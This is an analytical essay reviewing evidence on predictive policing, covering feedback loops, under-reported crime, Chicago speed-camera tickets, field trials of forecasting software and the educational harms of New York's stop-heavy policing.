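PredPol detected the largest share of crimes, on average, in seven of the eight set-ups. It also came closest to treating Black and White neighbourhoods equally in five set-ups when measured by their average share of officers, and in six when the researchers took crime into account. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods over time in all eight set-ups, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer map. By the last day, the longer map was the most accurate in six set-ups.

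Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most set-ups when it used all crimes. With all crimes included, some of the most over-policed areas were White ones, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. A feedback loop amplifies whatever pattern is in the records, and the poorest areas don't always have the most recorded crime.

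Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crime that happened, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and assumed that patrols deterred nobody. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how patrols would change crime in the real Baltimore. But they weaken the case for blaming the loop on forecasting software, because the simple maps produced it too. A police force that replaced PredPol with an analyst and a map could have the same problem.

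### Crimes that never reach the records

Using reported crime weakens the loop, but it can also mislead because reporting rates differ between districts. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries. If victims report 60 in one district and 30 in the other, a forecast based on those reports will put the burglary risk twice as high in the first.

In a 2021 study described by Semsar and colleagues, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova generated artificial crimes for Bogotá, matching them to how often people in each district were victims. They then removed the crimes that victims in each district would not have reported, and used the rest to test a formula like PredPol's and a simple moving average. Both methods placed fewer hot spots in districts with low reporting, regardless of how much crime those districts had. The study didn't simulate patrols, so a feedback loop could not have caused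 this.

Bad records would have led to too many police in some poor neighbourhoods of Oakland, but too few in districts of Bogotá where victims did not report crimes. Correcting the Bogotá data would increase patrols in those districts.

Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026), in *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, found a similar pattern in Chicago. They deleted half or all of the crime records from communities where one ethnic group was the majority, then trained a forecasting model on what was left. Usually, that group's share of the false alarms fell and its share of the missed crimes rose. The largest changes were for Black residents. Because they deleted records at random within each community, they tested how sensitive the model was to missing records, not how much crime goes unreported.

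When a victim reports a crime, it enters the record only if the police write it down. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research on Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class. People in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

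Crimes that nobody recorded are hard to correct for. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a way to compare similar areas and look for odd differences in their records. According to the paper, finding such a difference does not show how much crime is missing. An area may have few recorded burglaries because victims do not report them or because few burglaries happen there.

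### Who gets a response when crime rises?

Police can also respond differently to the same crime in different places. In 2022 Rotaru and colleagues published a model that forecast both crimes and arrests in Chicago, so they could raise the crime rate in the model and see how arrests would change.

An earlier version of the work, *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* (2019), reported that when crime rose, wealthier neighbourhoods got the expected response, while predicted arrests in disadvantaged neighbourhoods fell rapidly. The researchers suggested that police had limited resources and gave priority to wealthier areas. According to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), they used the finding to argue for moving patrols to where people need them most.

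These are a model's estimates of how police would react, and arrests are only one part of a police response. But the finding complicates the idea that poor neighbourhoods are simply over-policed. Residents may face many stops for broken brake lights and still wait too long for help after a robbery. More accurate crime data would not fix this if police already know about the robbery and send officers elsewhere.

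### A test with near-perfect detection

Traffic cameras show what harm can remain when detection is accurate. A speed camera measures every car that passes while it is switched on, so detection doesn't depend on a victim reporting the offence or an officer choosing whom to stop. In Chicago, people review the footage before the city sends a ticket, and in 2019 they confirmed fewer than a third of the possible violations.

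Chicago chooses where to put speed cameras in a way that resembles predictive policing, although the cameras don't forecast crime. It ranks the areas around schools and parks using past crashes. The cameras can show only part of the harm that enforcement does, because they cannot search a car or arrest its driver, and most of the harm they can do is financial.

ProPublica analysed 3.1 million camera tickets that Chicago residents received between 2015 and 2019. Households in majority-Black ZIP codes received about four tickets each, compared with more than three in majority-Hispanic ZIP codes and fewer than two in majority-white ones. Majority-Black ZIP codes had 27% of the city's households but 38% of the tickets, even though the city had spread the cameras roughly evenly.

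The city also hired two University of Illinois Chicago professors to study the cameras. In *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, Sutton and Tilahun (2022) compared each camera's tickets with the number of vehicles that passed it. After adjusting for factors such as nearby freeways, they found no statistically significant difference between cameras in majority-Black areas and those in majority-white or other areas. But when they traced the tickets to the vehicle owners' home addresses, majority-Black areas had the most tickets per household.

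Both results can be true if some people drive past more cameras. Sutton and Tilahun had no data on how far each household drove, so they used rough substitutes. Areas with more jobs and children per household got more tickets, and areas with more chain grocery shops nearby got fewer. The change in 2020 also fits this explanation. Black and Latino workers were less likely to have jobs they could do from home, and the ticket rate in majority-Black ZIP codes rose to more than three times the rate in majority-white ones.

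A resident who has to drive across the city for work and food has more chances to get a ticket than one who can walk to the shops. Even if a traffic camera is right about every car, people who have to drive because of where they live can still pay more in fines.

### Do the roads explain the gap?

ProPublica's reporters visited two speed cameras about 20 miles apart, both on roads with a 30 mph limit. One was beside a steel plant in a majority-Black neighbourhood, on a busy four-lane road with a pavement on only one side. The other was beside a park in a whiter, richer neighbourhood, on a two-lane street with a pedestrian island and bright crossings. In 2020 the first camera issued 22,389 tickets to drivers going at least 11 mph over the limit, and the second issued five.

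ProPublica also found that the ten speed camera locations with the most tickets of this kind were all on four-lane roads, and six were in majority-Black areas. It suggested that wide roads contributed to the racial gap. Streetsblog Chicago's *Road widths aren’t to blame for Chicago’s racial disparities* (2022) checked 160 speed cameras and disagreed. In majority-Black areas, 47% were on roads with four or more lanes, compared with 65% in majority-white areas.

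Streetsblog Chicago has the better evidence on road width because it counted nearly all the cameras, not just the extremes. But width is only one feature of a road, and Sutton and Tilahun found that speed cameras issued fewer tickets in places with more residents and a denser street network, where drivers may have more reasons to slow down.

Cameras within 350 feet of a freeway made up 13% of red-light cameras but issued 32% of the tickets. They accounted for 21% of the red-light cameras in majority-Black areas and about 10% in majority-white or other areas. Being near a freeway therefore explains part of the gap, even if the number of lanes does not.

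### The same ticket can cost more

A ticket for running a red light or going at least 11 mph over the limit cost every driver $100. Late penalties could raise that to $244. Sutton and Tilahun found that residents of low-income areas incurred late fees on 46% of their tickets, compared with 17% in upper-income areas. The number of tickets differed much less. Low-income areas received 23% of them and upper-income areas 19%.

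The average household paid $211 in fines and fees over four years, about 0.4% of one year's income. In some majority-Black areas, the figure was as high as 1.5%. People could also lose their cars over unpaid tickets. One man told ProPublica that he got 11 camera tickets in 2021, and the penalties came to more than $700. The city clamped his car, and he had to borrow money from his sister and take a second job. He accepted responsibility for the tickets, so his case does not depend on any mistake by the cameras.

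Five of his tickets were for going 6 or 7 mph over the limit. The city began fining drivers for this in March 2021, when it lowered the threshold from 10 mph to 6 mph over. In 2021 it issued more than 1.4 million tickets for going 6 to 10 mph over, more than in the previous eight years combined. The cameras could already measure those speeds, so the increase came from the city's decision to fine drivers for them.

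### What the cameras prevented

The cameras also made the roads safer. Sutton and Tilahun studied 101 speed camera sites and used the crash records of similar streets without cameras to estimate how many crashes would have happened at those sites if no cameras had been installed. Simply comparing crashes before and after installation could mislead, because cities tend to install cameras after a few bad years, and crashes often fall afterwards anyway.

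The cameras prevented an estimated 204 crashes involving injury or death between 2015 and 2017, a reduction of 12%. These included 36 fatal or severe crashes, a reduction of 15%. Black Chicagoans die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, according to a city report that ProPublica cites, so they may have had the most to gain. But the crash estimates are for sites, not groups of people, so they don't show who benefited.

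The benefit also varied greatly between sites. At 43 sites there were 294 fewer crashes than expected, while at 16 others there were 126 more. Sutton and Tilahun found little relationship between the number of tickets a camera issued and its effect on safety. This makes sense, since a camera that gets everyone to slow down will issue few tickets. It also means a camera can bring in a lot of money without preventing many crashes, so residents nearby may bear a net burden even if every ticket is correct.

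### Are cameras fairer than officers?

Accurate detection removes some unfairness. *Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) found that camera tickets in Chicago matched the racial mix of drivers more closely than police stops did. On a street where half the drivers were white, white drivers got just under 50% of camera tickets but made up less than 20% of police stops, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Black Chicago drivers more likely to be stopped by police* (2024).

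This comparison is based on the drivers on a road, whereas ProPublica's is based on the households in a neighbourhood. Even if a camera treats all passing drivers equally, residents of some neighbourhoods can still pay more in fines because they pass more cameras. Replacing officers with cameras would therefore help reduce biased stops, but it would not make the fines affordable or shorten commutes.

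The choice of location can also create a racial or ethnic gap in stops without any bias in how officers treat drivers. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* covers ten American cities. In each, areas with 10% of the residents had 56% to 76% of the police stops for speeding. The group stopped more than its share differed from city to city. When police concentrate their work this much, a small change in where they go can greatly change who gets stopped.

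### What better data could and could not fix

Better data could correct forecasts that send police to the wrong places. A force could leave drug arrests out of the data, adjust for where its officers have been, and use surveys to look for crimes that victims don't report. Some streets would then get fewer patrols and stops, and others would get more. The total would stay about the same, because the number of officers and boxes depends on the budget, not on the quality of the data.

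Even with perfect data, police might not spread patrols in proportion to crime. Suppose the officer with the urn knew that the crime rates were 10% in A and 11% in B. If her department ranked the neighbourhoods and sent her to the top one, as PredPol's list does with boxes, she would go to B every day, just as she eventually would under the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues' correction avoids this only because their officer divides her time in proportion to the forecast.

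Some differences in crime between neighbourhoods are also real. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) sorts Chicago's crimes by how much their recorded rates depend on where officers go. The homicide rate depends on this least, since police usually learn of a killing whether or not they were patrolling nearby. Yet homicide had the strongest correlation with the percentage of Black residents, at 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the offences that depend most on officers' choices. Removing the effect of patrols from the records would still leave large differences in serious violence between neighbourhoods.

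*Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) argues that all prediction carries past inequality into the future, and compares a forecast to a mirror. If poverty and segregation have exposed one group to more crime, an accurate forecast will show that group facing more crime in future, and so will an honest human judge's guess. Adjusting the algorithm until the groups look equal distorts the forecast without changing the inequality it reflects, and replacing the algorithm with human judgement makes the forecast less precise.

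Mayson writes about risk scores for individuals, but her advice also applies to places. She thinks that data which do not fairly represent serious crime cannot justify coercion, and that arrests should not be predicted instead just because they are easier to count. If the data are fair, she would tackle inequality by changing the response to high risk. A city could offer people at high risk help instead of restraining them.

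Mayson is right that accuracy alone will not make the results equal, but her comparison of prediction to a mirror leaves out that a forecast can change which streets get patrols and whose offences police discover. Better data could spare residents the stops that result from a mistaken forecast or a biased officer, but a correct ticket could still turn into debt, and an arrest could still harm the offender's children. Those harms depend on what officials do with the information. In 2022, for example, Chicago began offering low-income residents a 50% discount on traffic tickets, which made the fines easier to pay without changing the cameras.

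## What happened to crime and arrests where police followed forecasts?

Officers patrol with or without a forecast, so a field test has to compare following the forecast with another way of policing. Tests in Los Angeles and in Shreveport, Louisiana, compared it with using a map of hot spots, and a test in Philadelphia compared it with ordinary policing without the software. The economist Ranae Jabri studied a city where PredPol kept producing its list of boxes after officers stopped receiving it.

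Even if police make no more arrests when they follow a forecast than when they follow an analyst's map, they may make more arrests with either one than they would on untargeted patrol.

### Algorithm against analyst in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues ran their trial in three police divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, an analyst and the algorithm each drew up a map of boxes to patrol, and officers received one of the two at random. The two kinds of map looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds. The algorithm supplied the map on 249 days and the analysts on 261. Officers had boxes to patrol on all of those days, so the trial can't show what would have happened without the boxes.

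The researchers' main result comes from comparing days with more and less patrol time. They fitted this formula separately to the algorithm's days and the analysts' days:

crimes in a division that day = the division's usual number + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

Every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes is estimated to have reduced crime by about one offence. At the average amount of patrol, this came to 4.3 fewer burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles per division each week, a fall of 7.4%. For the analysts' boxes, the estimated effect was less than half as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

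The random draw determined which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They went there when they had no calls to answer. A day with many burglaries probably leaves less free time, so more crime may have led to less patrolling. That would make β negative even if the patrols prevented no crime.

Busy days would have affected both maps, so comparing the two values of β should remove much of this problem. But Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

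A simpler check is to use Mohler and colleagues' published counts to compare total crime on the algorithm's days and the analyst's days. Foothill had 346 of the target crimes on the algorithm's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62 days. Southwest had 981 on the algorithm's 117 days and 986 on the analyst's 117 days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. The algorithm's days had slightly less crime in all three divisions, but chance alone could easily produce gaps this small. The trial was also too small to rule out a real advantage of a few per cent.

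The patrol times may be unreliable too. Officers recorded them by using their car terminals to log in and out of each box. According to Law360 Canada, a later audit by a police inspector general found that officers' logs of time in PredPol boxes often differed widely from the software's automatic measurements.

Mohler and colleagues projected that the algorithm would save $17.3 million a year across Los Angeles, compared with not patrolling the boxes. They counted what crime costs victims, the police and courts, and offenders. They did not subtract anything for the stops and citations that patrols might bring, so the figure covers only the benefit.

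Five of the paper's seven authors had ties to PredPol, two as co-founders and three on its advisory board. The other two worked for the police forces in the study. The authors disclosed the company ties, and the random draw limited how much they could influence the results. Still, an independent team would have been better placed to judge the product.

### Twice as many arrests in the boxes

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom co-founded PredPol, used the same trial to study arrests. Across whole divisions, police made about as many arrests on days when they used the algorithm's forecasts as on days when they used the analysts', with a slight fall in Southwest that may be due to chance. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly either.

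But inside the boxes, police made roughly twice as many arrests with the algorithm's map as with the analysts'. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. In North Hollywood, there were 7.0 arrests per 100 reported crimes in the analysts' boxes and 5.6 in the algorithm's. In Southwest, the figures were 10.3 and 10.7. In Foothill, the rate was clearly lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5 compared with 14.9 in the analysts'.

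Dividing arrests by crimes is a reasonable way to check whether the map made officers quicker to arrest people. But the number of arrests on a street also matters to the families who live there, and the algorithm concentrated arrests on certain streets. It kept most of its boxes in Southwest for weeks, while the analyst chose only 27% of boxes again the next day and 3% after thirty days. The algorithm could therefore bring more arrests to the same few streets without changing a division's total.

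Some of those arrests may have been of burglars whom residents were glad to see caught. The counts cover all offences, so they don't show how many arrests were for burglary and how many were for something like the pills in Box A.

Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops that ended without an arrest, which are far more common. They report that only 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public, about 1.5 million a year, are arrests. They think stops probably did not rise during the trial, because arrests would probably have risen too. That is reassuring about the divisions as a whole, but the same reasoning suggests that stops probably did increase inside the boxes, where arrests doubled.

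The comparison showed no sign that switching from an analyst to this algorithm changed the racial mix of arrests. It would not reveal racial bias if the analyst's and the algorithm's maps both led officers to make biased arrests.

### The boxes that officers never received

Jabri's working paper comes closer to showing the effect of telling police to patrol a risky block. It covers an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. On 20 November 2019 the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used in the day shift's forecasts. The new boxes were still labelled "All Crimes", so officers had little reason to notice the change. The official in charge told Jabri that the timing was random.

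PredPol kept calculating the old list in the background. Suppose Box A was on the old list one day in October, so officers had instructions to patrol it. One day in December it was on the old list again, but burglaries elsewhere had pushed it off the new one, so officers had no instructions to go there. Its predicted risk was similar on both days.

Jabri used many such cases to estimate

crimes in a box on a shift = βD + δO + ξN + recent crime + box + district and day

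O is 1 if a box is on the old list, whether or not officers received that list, and 0 otherwise, so δ measures how much more crime these boxes have when officers aren't told to go there. D is 1 only if the box is on the old list and officers received that list, so β is the effect of telling officers to go there. N is 1 if the box is on the new list that officers received after the change. The last three terms adjust for the box's recent crimes, its permanent features and anything that affected the whole district that day.

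The data cover 8,224 boxes over 286 day shifts, ending in March 2020 as the pandemic began. The main results below are per 1,000 listings, where a listing is one box on the officers' list for one shift. The margin of error is for 95% confidence.

| Outcome | Average in listed boxes | Effect of telling officers to go | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crimes in the box | 9.35 | −2.91 | ±2.90 |
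| Serious crimes in the box and the eight around it | 25.33 | −4.84 | ±4.40 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.68 | +0.78 | ±0.84 |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.49 | +0.58 | ±0.51 |

Serious crimes (aggravated assault, burglary, robbery and vehicle theft) fell by almost a third of the average for listed boxes, although the margin of error only just excludes zero. With 24 boxes per district, this amounts to about one serious crime prevented in each district every two weeks. That matters to the people who would have been victims, but few residents would notice it.

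Crime did not seem to move into the surrounding boxes. Together, those eight boxes had about two fewer serious crimes per 1,000 listings, whereas displacement would have increased crime there. Jabri did not test whether crime moved further away or to a later shift.

The increase in traffic incidents might be due to chance, but we would also expect it if officers stopped more cars in the boxes. If the estimates are right, the patrols prevented nearly four serious crimes for each extra traffic incident. But the data include only incidents that led to a report, so the number of extra stops could be much higher.

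### How sure is the fall in crime?

The police Jabri studied did not track their cars, so nobody knows how often officers went to the boxes. Jabri takes the rise in calls about shots fired as a sign that officers went there, because they may hear gunfire themselves and residents may be more willing to report it when police are near. This evidence is indirect because an increase in shootings would also produce more calls. The estimated rise is larger than the average number of calls, which shows how imprecise it is.

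The table estimates the effect of putting a box on the list, whether or not officers visited it. This is the effect a police chief would want to know when deciding whether to buy the software. If officers often ignored the list, the effect of an actual visit would be larger than the table suggests.

The comparison also mixes seasons. Officers received the old list from May to November, while the undelivered boxes all date from the following winter. The formula removes seasonal changes shared by a whole district, but not changes specific to its riskiest blocks. If crime rises more on those blocks than elsewhere in winter, their relatively lower crime in summer will look like an effect of the patrols.

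Jabri therefore tried a second method that doesn't depend on the November change, using a neural network to reconstruct PredPol's risk scores from past crimes. The network correctly classified 92% of boxes as on or off the list. Jabri then compared boxes just above the cut-off with boxes just below it, which should have had nearly the same risk. The boxes just above it had about 5 fewer serious crimes per 1,000 listings. This supports the main finding that crime fell, but the effect is much larger than the first estimate, so its size remains uncertain. Jabri's 2021 draft and the 2023 version reach the same main conclusions.

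The results also suggest that a feedback loop can either raise or lower a box's future score. PredPol used robberies and calls about shots fired as inputs, so preventing a robbery lowers the score and an extra call about shots fired raises it. Traffic incidents were not an input in this jurisdiction, but if they had been, stopping more cars in a box would have helped keep it on the list.

### Why the racial gap in arrests widened

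Jabri applied the same method to arrests and found that the effects differed by race. The table shows arrests for serious violent crime (aggravated assault and robbery) per 1,000 listings.

| Area and group | Expected without the patrol instruction | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Box: white people | 0.41 | −0.34 (−82%) |
| Box: Black people | 0.99 | −0.08 (−8%) |
| Box and surroundings: white people | 0.94 | −0.64 (−68%) |
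| Box and surroundings: Black people | 1.95 | +0.47 (+24%) |

Only the two declines for white people are statistically distinguishable from zero. The racial gap in violent crime arrests therefore widened mainly because police arrested fewer white people. There is no clear evidence that police arrested more Black people for violence.

The patrols may have deterred white offenders more, or they may have deterred everyone equally and officers then arrested a larger share of the Black suspects who remained. Jabri thinks the results are consistent with officers enforcing the law more heavily against Black people in the boxes, but arrest counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

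The net burden on Black families depends on the explanation. A Black family is harmed if police arrest its members for things officers would have overlooked on another street, but a fall in arrests of white people does not harm it directly.

Traffic arrests fit that second description better. The gap widened because police seem to have arrested more Black people, with no clear change for white or Hispanic people. The increase is only marginally significant, but the difference between Black and white people is significant at the usual level. Officers have more discretion in traffic cases than in robberies, so their choices are a more plausible cause.

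For property crime, arrests of Black and white people both appeared to fall, and the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant. Jabri made eight comparisons between racial groups, and two were significant at the 5% level. With that many comparisons and so few arrests, one of the two could easily be due to chance. I would want to see the traffic result repeated in a second city before relying on it.

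### What should officers do in a box?

Visible patrol and police contact can have very different side effects, so it would help to know which one reduces crime. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested three ways of responding to the same kind of forecast. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five:

- In the first group, officers heard about the boxes at roll call and went there when they could.
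- In the second, a marked police car also patrolled the boxes full-time.
- In the third, an unmarked car did so, often with officers in plain clothes.
- In the fourth, police carried on as usual and had no access to the software.

The software, HunchLab, chose three boxes per district each day. The researchers tested it on property crime during the day for three months in the summer of 2015, and then on violent crime in the evening for three months in the winter. They counted crimes in the boxes and the squares around them, because a car cannot patrol one city block without driving through the blocks around it.

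Districts with marked cars had 31% less property crime than the control districts, but the range of plausible effects runs from 73% less crime to 78% more. The five control districts together had only 68 property crimes in the target areas over the summer, so a 31% fall means roughly 20 fewer crimes. Crime also seemed to be lower in the eight hours after the marked cars left, when it would be expected to rise if offenders had simply waited, but this result too could be due to chance.

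The other two responses did not appear to reduce property crime. The results for violent crime were even less informative, because the control districts' target areas had only 24 violent crimes in three months. Estimated violent crime was 4% to 56% higher in the three groups that used the software, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

If the marked cars did reduce crime, the most likely reason is that people saw them. This would be good news for residents, because a car can be visible without its officers stopping anyone. But Ratcliffe and colleagues did not report how many people officers stopped or arrested in the boxes, so we cannot tell whether any reduction came without extra stops or arrests.

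The trial also tested the software under two unusual conditions that made its forecasts less accurate. It had to choose three boxes even in quiet districts, and it shuffled its choices slightly because officers in another city had found it boring to visit the same places. Researchers who rode along on 101 shifts found that officers often spent time outside the boxes. The dedicated cars had to come from other work, which may have slowed responses to emergency calls outside the target areas.

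Unlike PredPol, HunchLab could use poverty data directly, including median household income, rents, vacant homes and the share of households with no income. The researchers could not tell whether a neighbourhood's poverty had helped bring police there. By the time they wrote their paper, the software had changed hands and the logs showing which inputs mattered were no longer available.

### Forecasts against hot spot maps in Shreveport

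Shreveport's police built their own forecasting model and tested it in 2012. RAND, an American research organisation, evaluated the trial. Three districts received the model's maps of blocks at higher risk of property crime, along with overtime money for special operations there. Three similar districts also received overtime money but used it in places with recent property crime.

The model produced new forecasts each month. Its inputs included juvenile arrest records and calls about disorder as well as past property crime, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*. The arrest records made the model more vulnerable to a feedback loop than one based only on burglary reports.

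The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found no statistical evidence that the programme reduced crime. With only six districts, the trial could have missed a modest effect. Police in both groups of districts also ran extra operations in high-crime places, so the result provides little evidence about whether those operations worked. RAND did list improved community relations among the programme's successes, which suggests that extra police attention is not always unwelcome.

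According to the National Institute of Justice, which funded the trial, RAND's researchers recommend that future studies check whether a forecast and a hot spot map send officers to different places. If the maps are nearly the same, neither the benefits nor the harms can differ much. They also recommend giving both groups the same operations and amount of effort, so that only their maps differ.

The outcome was similar in a randomised trial in Montevideo, where crime did not differ significantly between precincts that used American forecasting software and precincts that relied on local analysts. This result and the crime totals in Los Angeles make it doubtful that forecasting software prevents much more crime than a competent analyst does. They do not show that patrolling high-crime places is useless, since the analysts also sent officers to such places.

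### Where does the crime go?

If a patrol moves a burglary to the next street, it helps one household but harms another. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a study in which more than 130 offenders imagined two police cars passing within a short time. Of these, 63% said they would commit the crime at another time or place, and 23% said they would give up for the day. Their answers are hypothetical, but they suggest displacement is a serious possibility.

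*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), by Blattman, Green and colleagues, describes a large randomised experiment across Bogotá. The city increased policing and municipal services on high-crime streets. It did not use forecasting software, so this is evidence about hot spots policing in general.

Displacement can make a patrol look more effective than it is. Suppose two streets have 10 crimes each, and police patrol only the first. Two crimes move from the first street to the second, leaving 8 and 12. A simple comparison would suggest that patrols prevented four crimes, but the total is still 20. The risk of this error is greater in a city-wide experiment, because many untreated streets are close to treated ones. The researchers designed their analysis to allow for spillovers.

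Blattman and colleagues found that the extra police and services had modest direct effects, even on the streets with the most crime. In most cases, crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. Property crime seemed to move most easily, while violent crime may not have moved. The researchers suggest that somebody who wants money will look for another target, whereas a fight that a patrol prevents may never happen elsewhere.

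Jabri found no such movement to adjacent boxes, and suggests this may be because offenders can't avoid boxes that change every shift as easily as they can learn to avoid a permanent hot spot. In Jabri's jurisdiction, 83% of the boxes on the old list appeared for 30 daytime shifts or fewer over more than nine months. This explanation fits Los Angeles less well, because the algorithm there chose nearly the same boxes every day.

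The difference matters for forecasts of burglary and car theft. If patrols mostly move these crimes nearby, residents of the listed boxes get less crime but more police contact, while their neighbours get more crime. The case for patrols is stronger for violence, but the Philadelphia trial had fewer violent crimes to study than any other kind.

### What the trials left out

The field evidence is getting old. The Los Angeles and Shreveport trials ran from 2011 to 2013, the Philadelphia trial ended in January 2016, and Jabri's data end in March 2020. The 2026 Baltimore study by Semsar and colleagues was only a simulation. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) still lists the lack of impact evaluation among its concerns about hotspot forecasting, as well as the risk of "opportunist" arrests by officers sent to an area. One of its examples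 is a knife crime model used by West Midlands Police in England.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether patrols had different effects in poor neighbourhoods. Ratcliffe and colleagues used income data to make their groups of districts comparable, but in their main results they did not report whether effects differed in poorer districts. Race is an unreliable substitute for income, because a city's Black neighbourhoods and its poor neighbourhoods only partly overlap. There is almost as little evidence on police stops. Jabri counted reported traffic incidents, and RAND counted field interview cards, on which officers record whom they have questioned.

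The table shows what each study measured. A dash means that the outcome is not among its main results.

| Place | Crime | Arrests | Stops | Displacement | Race | Neighbourhood income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Yes | Yes | – | Only within division totals | Arrests | – |
| Unnamed PredPol jurisdiction | Yes | Yes | Reported traffic incidents | Eight surrounding boxes | Arrests | – |
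| Philadelphia | Yes | – | – | Next eight hours | – | – |
| Shreveport | Yes | – | Field interview cards | – | – | – |
| Bogotá | Yes | – | – | Neighbouring streets | – | – |

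## What does more police contact do to the people who live nearby?

The field trials of forecasting software measured crime and sometimes arrests, but not how children in the forecast areas did at school or whether their parents became more anxious or stopped voting. The best evidence on these questions comes from studies of patrol surges and stop-and-search programmes, which also sent officers to high-crime places but used no forecasting algorithm.

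Much of this research is about New York, where police recorded more than 4 million pedestrian stops between 2004 and 2012. Several of the studies cover everyone of a certain age in an area, so they can detect effects on people whom police never stopped, which Huq calls spillovers.

### Test scores in New York's impact zones

In January 2004, the New York police sent about 1,500 recent police academy graduates to high-crime areas called impact zones. Supervisors encouraged them to stop many pedestrians and to arrest people for minor offences. Pedestrian stops in the zones rose by 33% and misdemeanour arrests by 11%, while arrests for serious crimes hardly changed. The department added, moved or removed zones about every six months.

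Legewie and Fagan (2019), in *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth*, combined data on the impact zones with the test scores of more than 250,000 Black and Hispanic students aged 9 to 15. Students in impact zones lived in neighbourhoods with an average poverty rate of 35%, compared with 25% for all students. Comparing their scores with everyone else's would therefore mix the effects of policing with those of poverty. Legewie and Fagan instead compared changes in scores over time, using only areas that were impact zones at some point.

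Suppose the average score in one area falls from −0.30 to −0.40 when it becomes a zone. In a second area, which becomes a zone two years later, it falls from −0.30 to −0.32 over the same period. The estimated effect of the zone is −0.10 − (−0.02) = −0.08. The full model is

test score = student's usual level + area's usual level + grade and year + δ × share of the school year in a zone + recent crime + student's circumstances

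Here δ is the effect of living in a zone for a whole school year. The student's circumstances are whether they are eligible for free lunch and whether they are an English learner. The table shows the effect on English scores, in standard deviations.

| Students | Age 9 | Age 11 | Age 13 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black boys | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Black girls | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
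| Hispanic boys | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

A fall of 0.15 would move a student from the city's 50th percentile to about the 44th. A fall of that size is about a fifth of the gap between Black and white students. Maths scores also fell for older Black boys, but by less. The effect on English scores shrank over the two years after a zone ended.

The tests stop at eighth grade, so most of the 15-year-olds in the data had probably repeated a year. The estimate for 15-year-olds, which is the largest, therefore mostly describes boys who were already behind at school. The estimate for 13-year-olds is a better guide to the typical teenager.

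Police rarely stopped boys of 12 or 13, yet their scores had already begun to fall. This suggests that some of the harm came from seeing friends or relatives stopped, or hearing about it. Black boys aged 13 to 15 also missed about one more day of school a year. Their survey answers about trusting their teachers and feeling welcome at school did not change. Legewie and Fagan had no health data, so they could not test whether stress was part of the explanation.

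The study's main weakness is that police did not choose the zones at random. Violent crime was almost 10% higher than in the comparison areas just before a zone began, and violence can itself lower test scores. Legewie and Fagan adjusted for recent crime and found no sign that scores were already falling before the zones began. They also found that violence lowered scores for most groups of students, whereas the zones lowered them only for Black boys, which makes crime an unlikely explanation for the boys' lower scores.

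The lack of any effect on Hispanic boys is harder to explain. Stops in the zones rose by 25% for Hispanic people and 35% for Black people. That difference seems too small to explain harm in only one group.

Violent crime fell during the programme to about 5% below the level in the comparison areas. Safer streets should have raised scores, so the estimates for Black boys already include any such benefit.

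### What happened when the commander changed?

Bacher-Hicks and de la Campa (2020), in *Social Costs of Proactive Policing*, found another way to separate the effects of stops from those of crime. Each New York precinct has a commander who plans its patrols and moves on after 2.4 years on average. Under some commanders, officers make more stops in whichever precinct the commander runs. The researchers estimated this tendency from each commander's record in other precincts and used it to predict how stops would change when the commander took over a new one. They then looked at the later outcomes of students who had attended middle school in that precinct.

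A commander one standard deviation above average added about 30 stops a month to a precinct's average of 507. Among Black students, high school graduation fell by 1.8 percentage points from 70%, and college enrolment fell by 2.5 points from 48%. Hispanic students saw no clear effect on either outcome. White and Asian students became slightly more likely to graduate.

These effects look too big for such a small change in policing. If they grew in proportion to the number of stops, abolishing all 507 would raise Black students' college enrolment by about 42 points, which is not credible. The first few extra stops may do the most damage, or commanders who favour stops may also do other things that harm Black students. Data on later students could help to settle this, because after 2013, when New York had largely given up mass stops, a commander's record no longer predicted how many stops a precinct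 would make. If Black students still did worse under the same commanders, the commanders' other habits would more likely be the cause.

The two studies also had different results for girls. Legewie and Fagan found no effect on Black girls' test scores, but Bacher-Hicks and de la Campa found that Black girls' graduation rate fell almost as much as Black boys'. Test scores and graduation are different outcomes, but the results still leave it unclear who is harmed.

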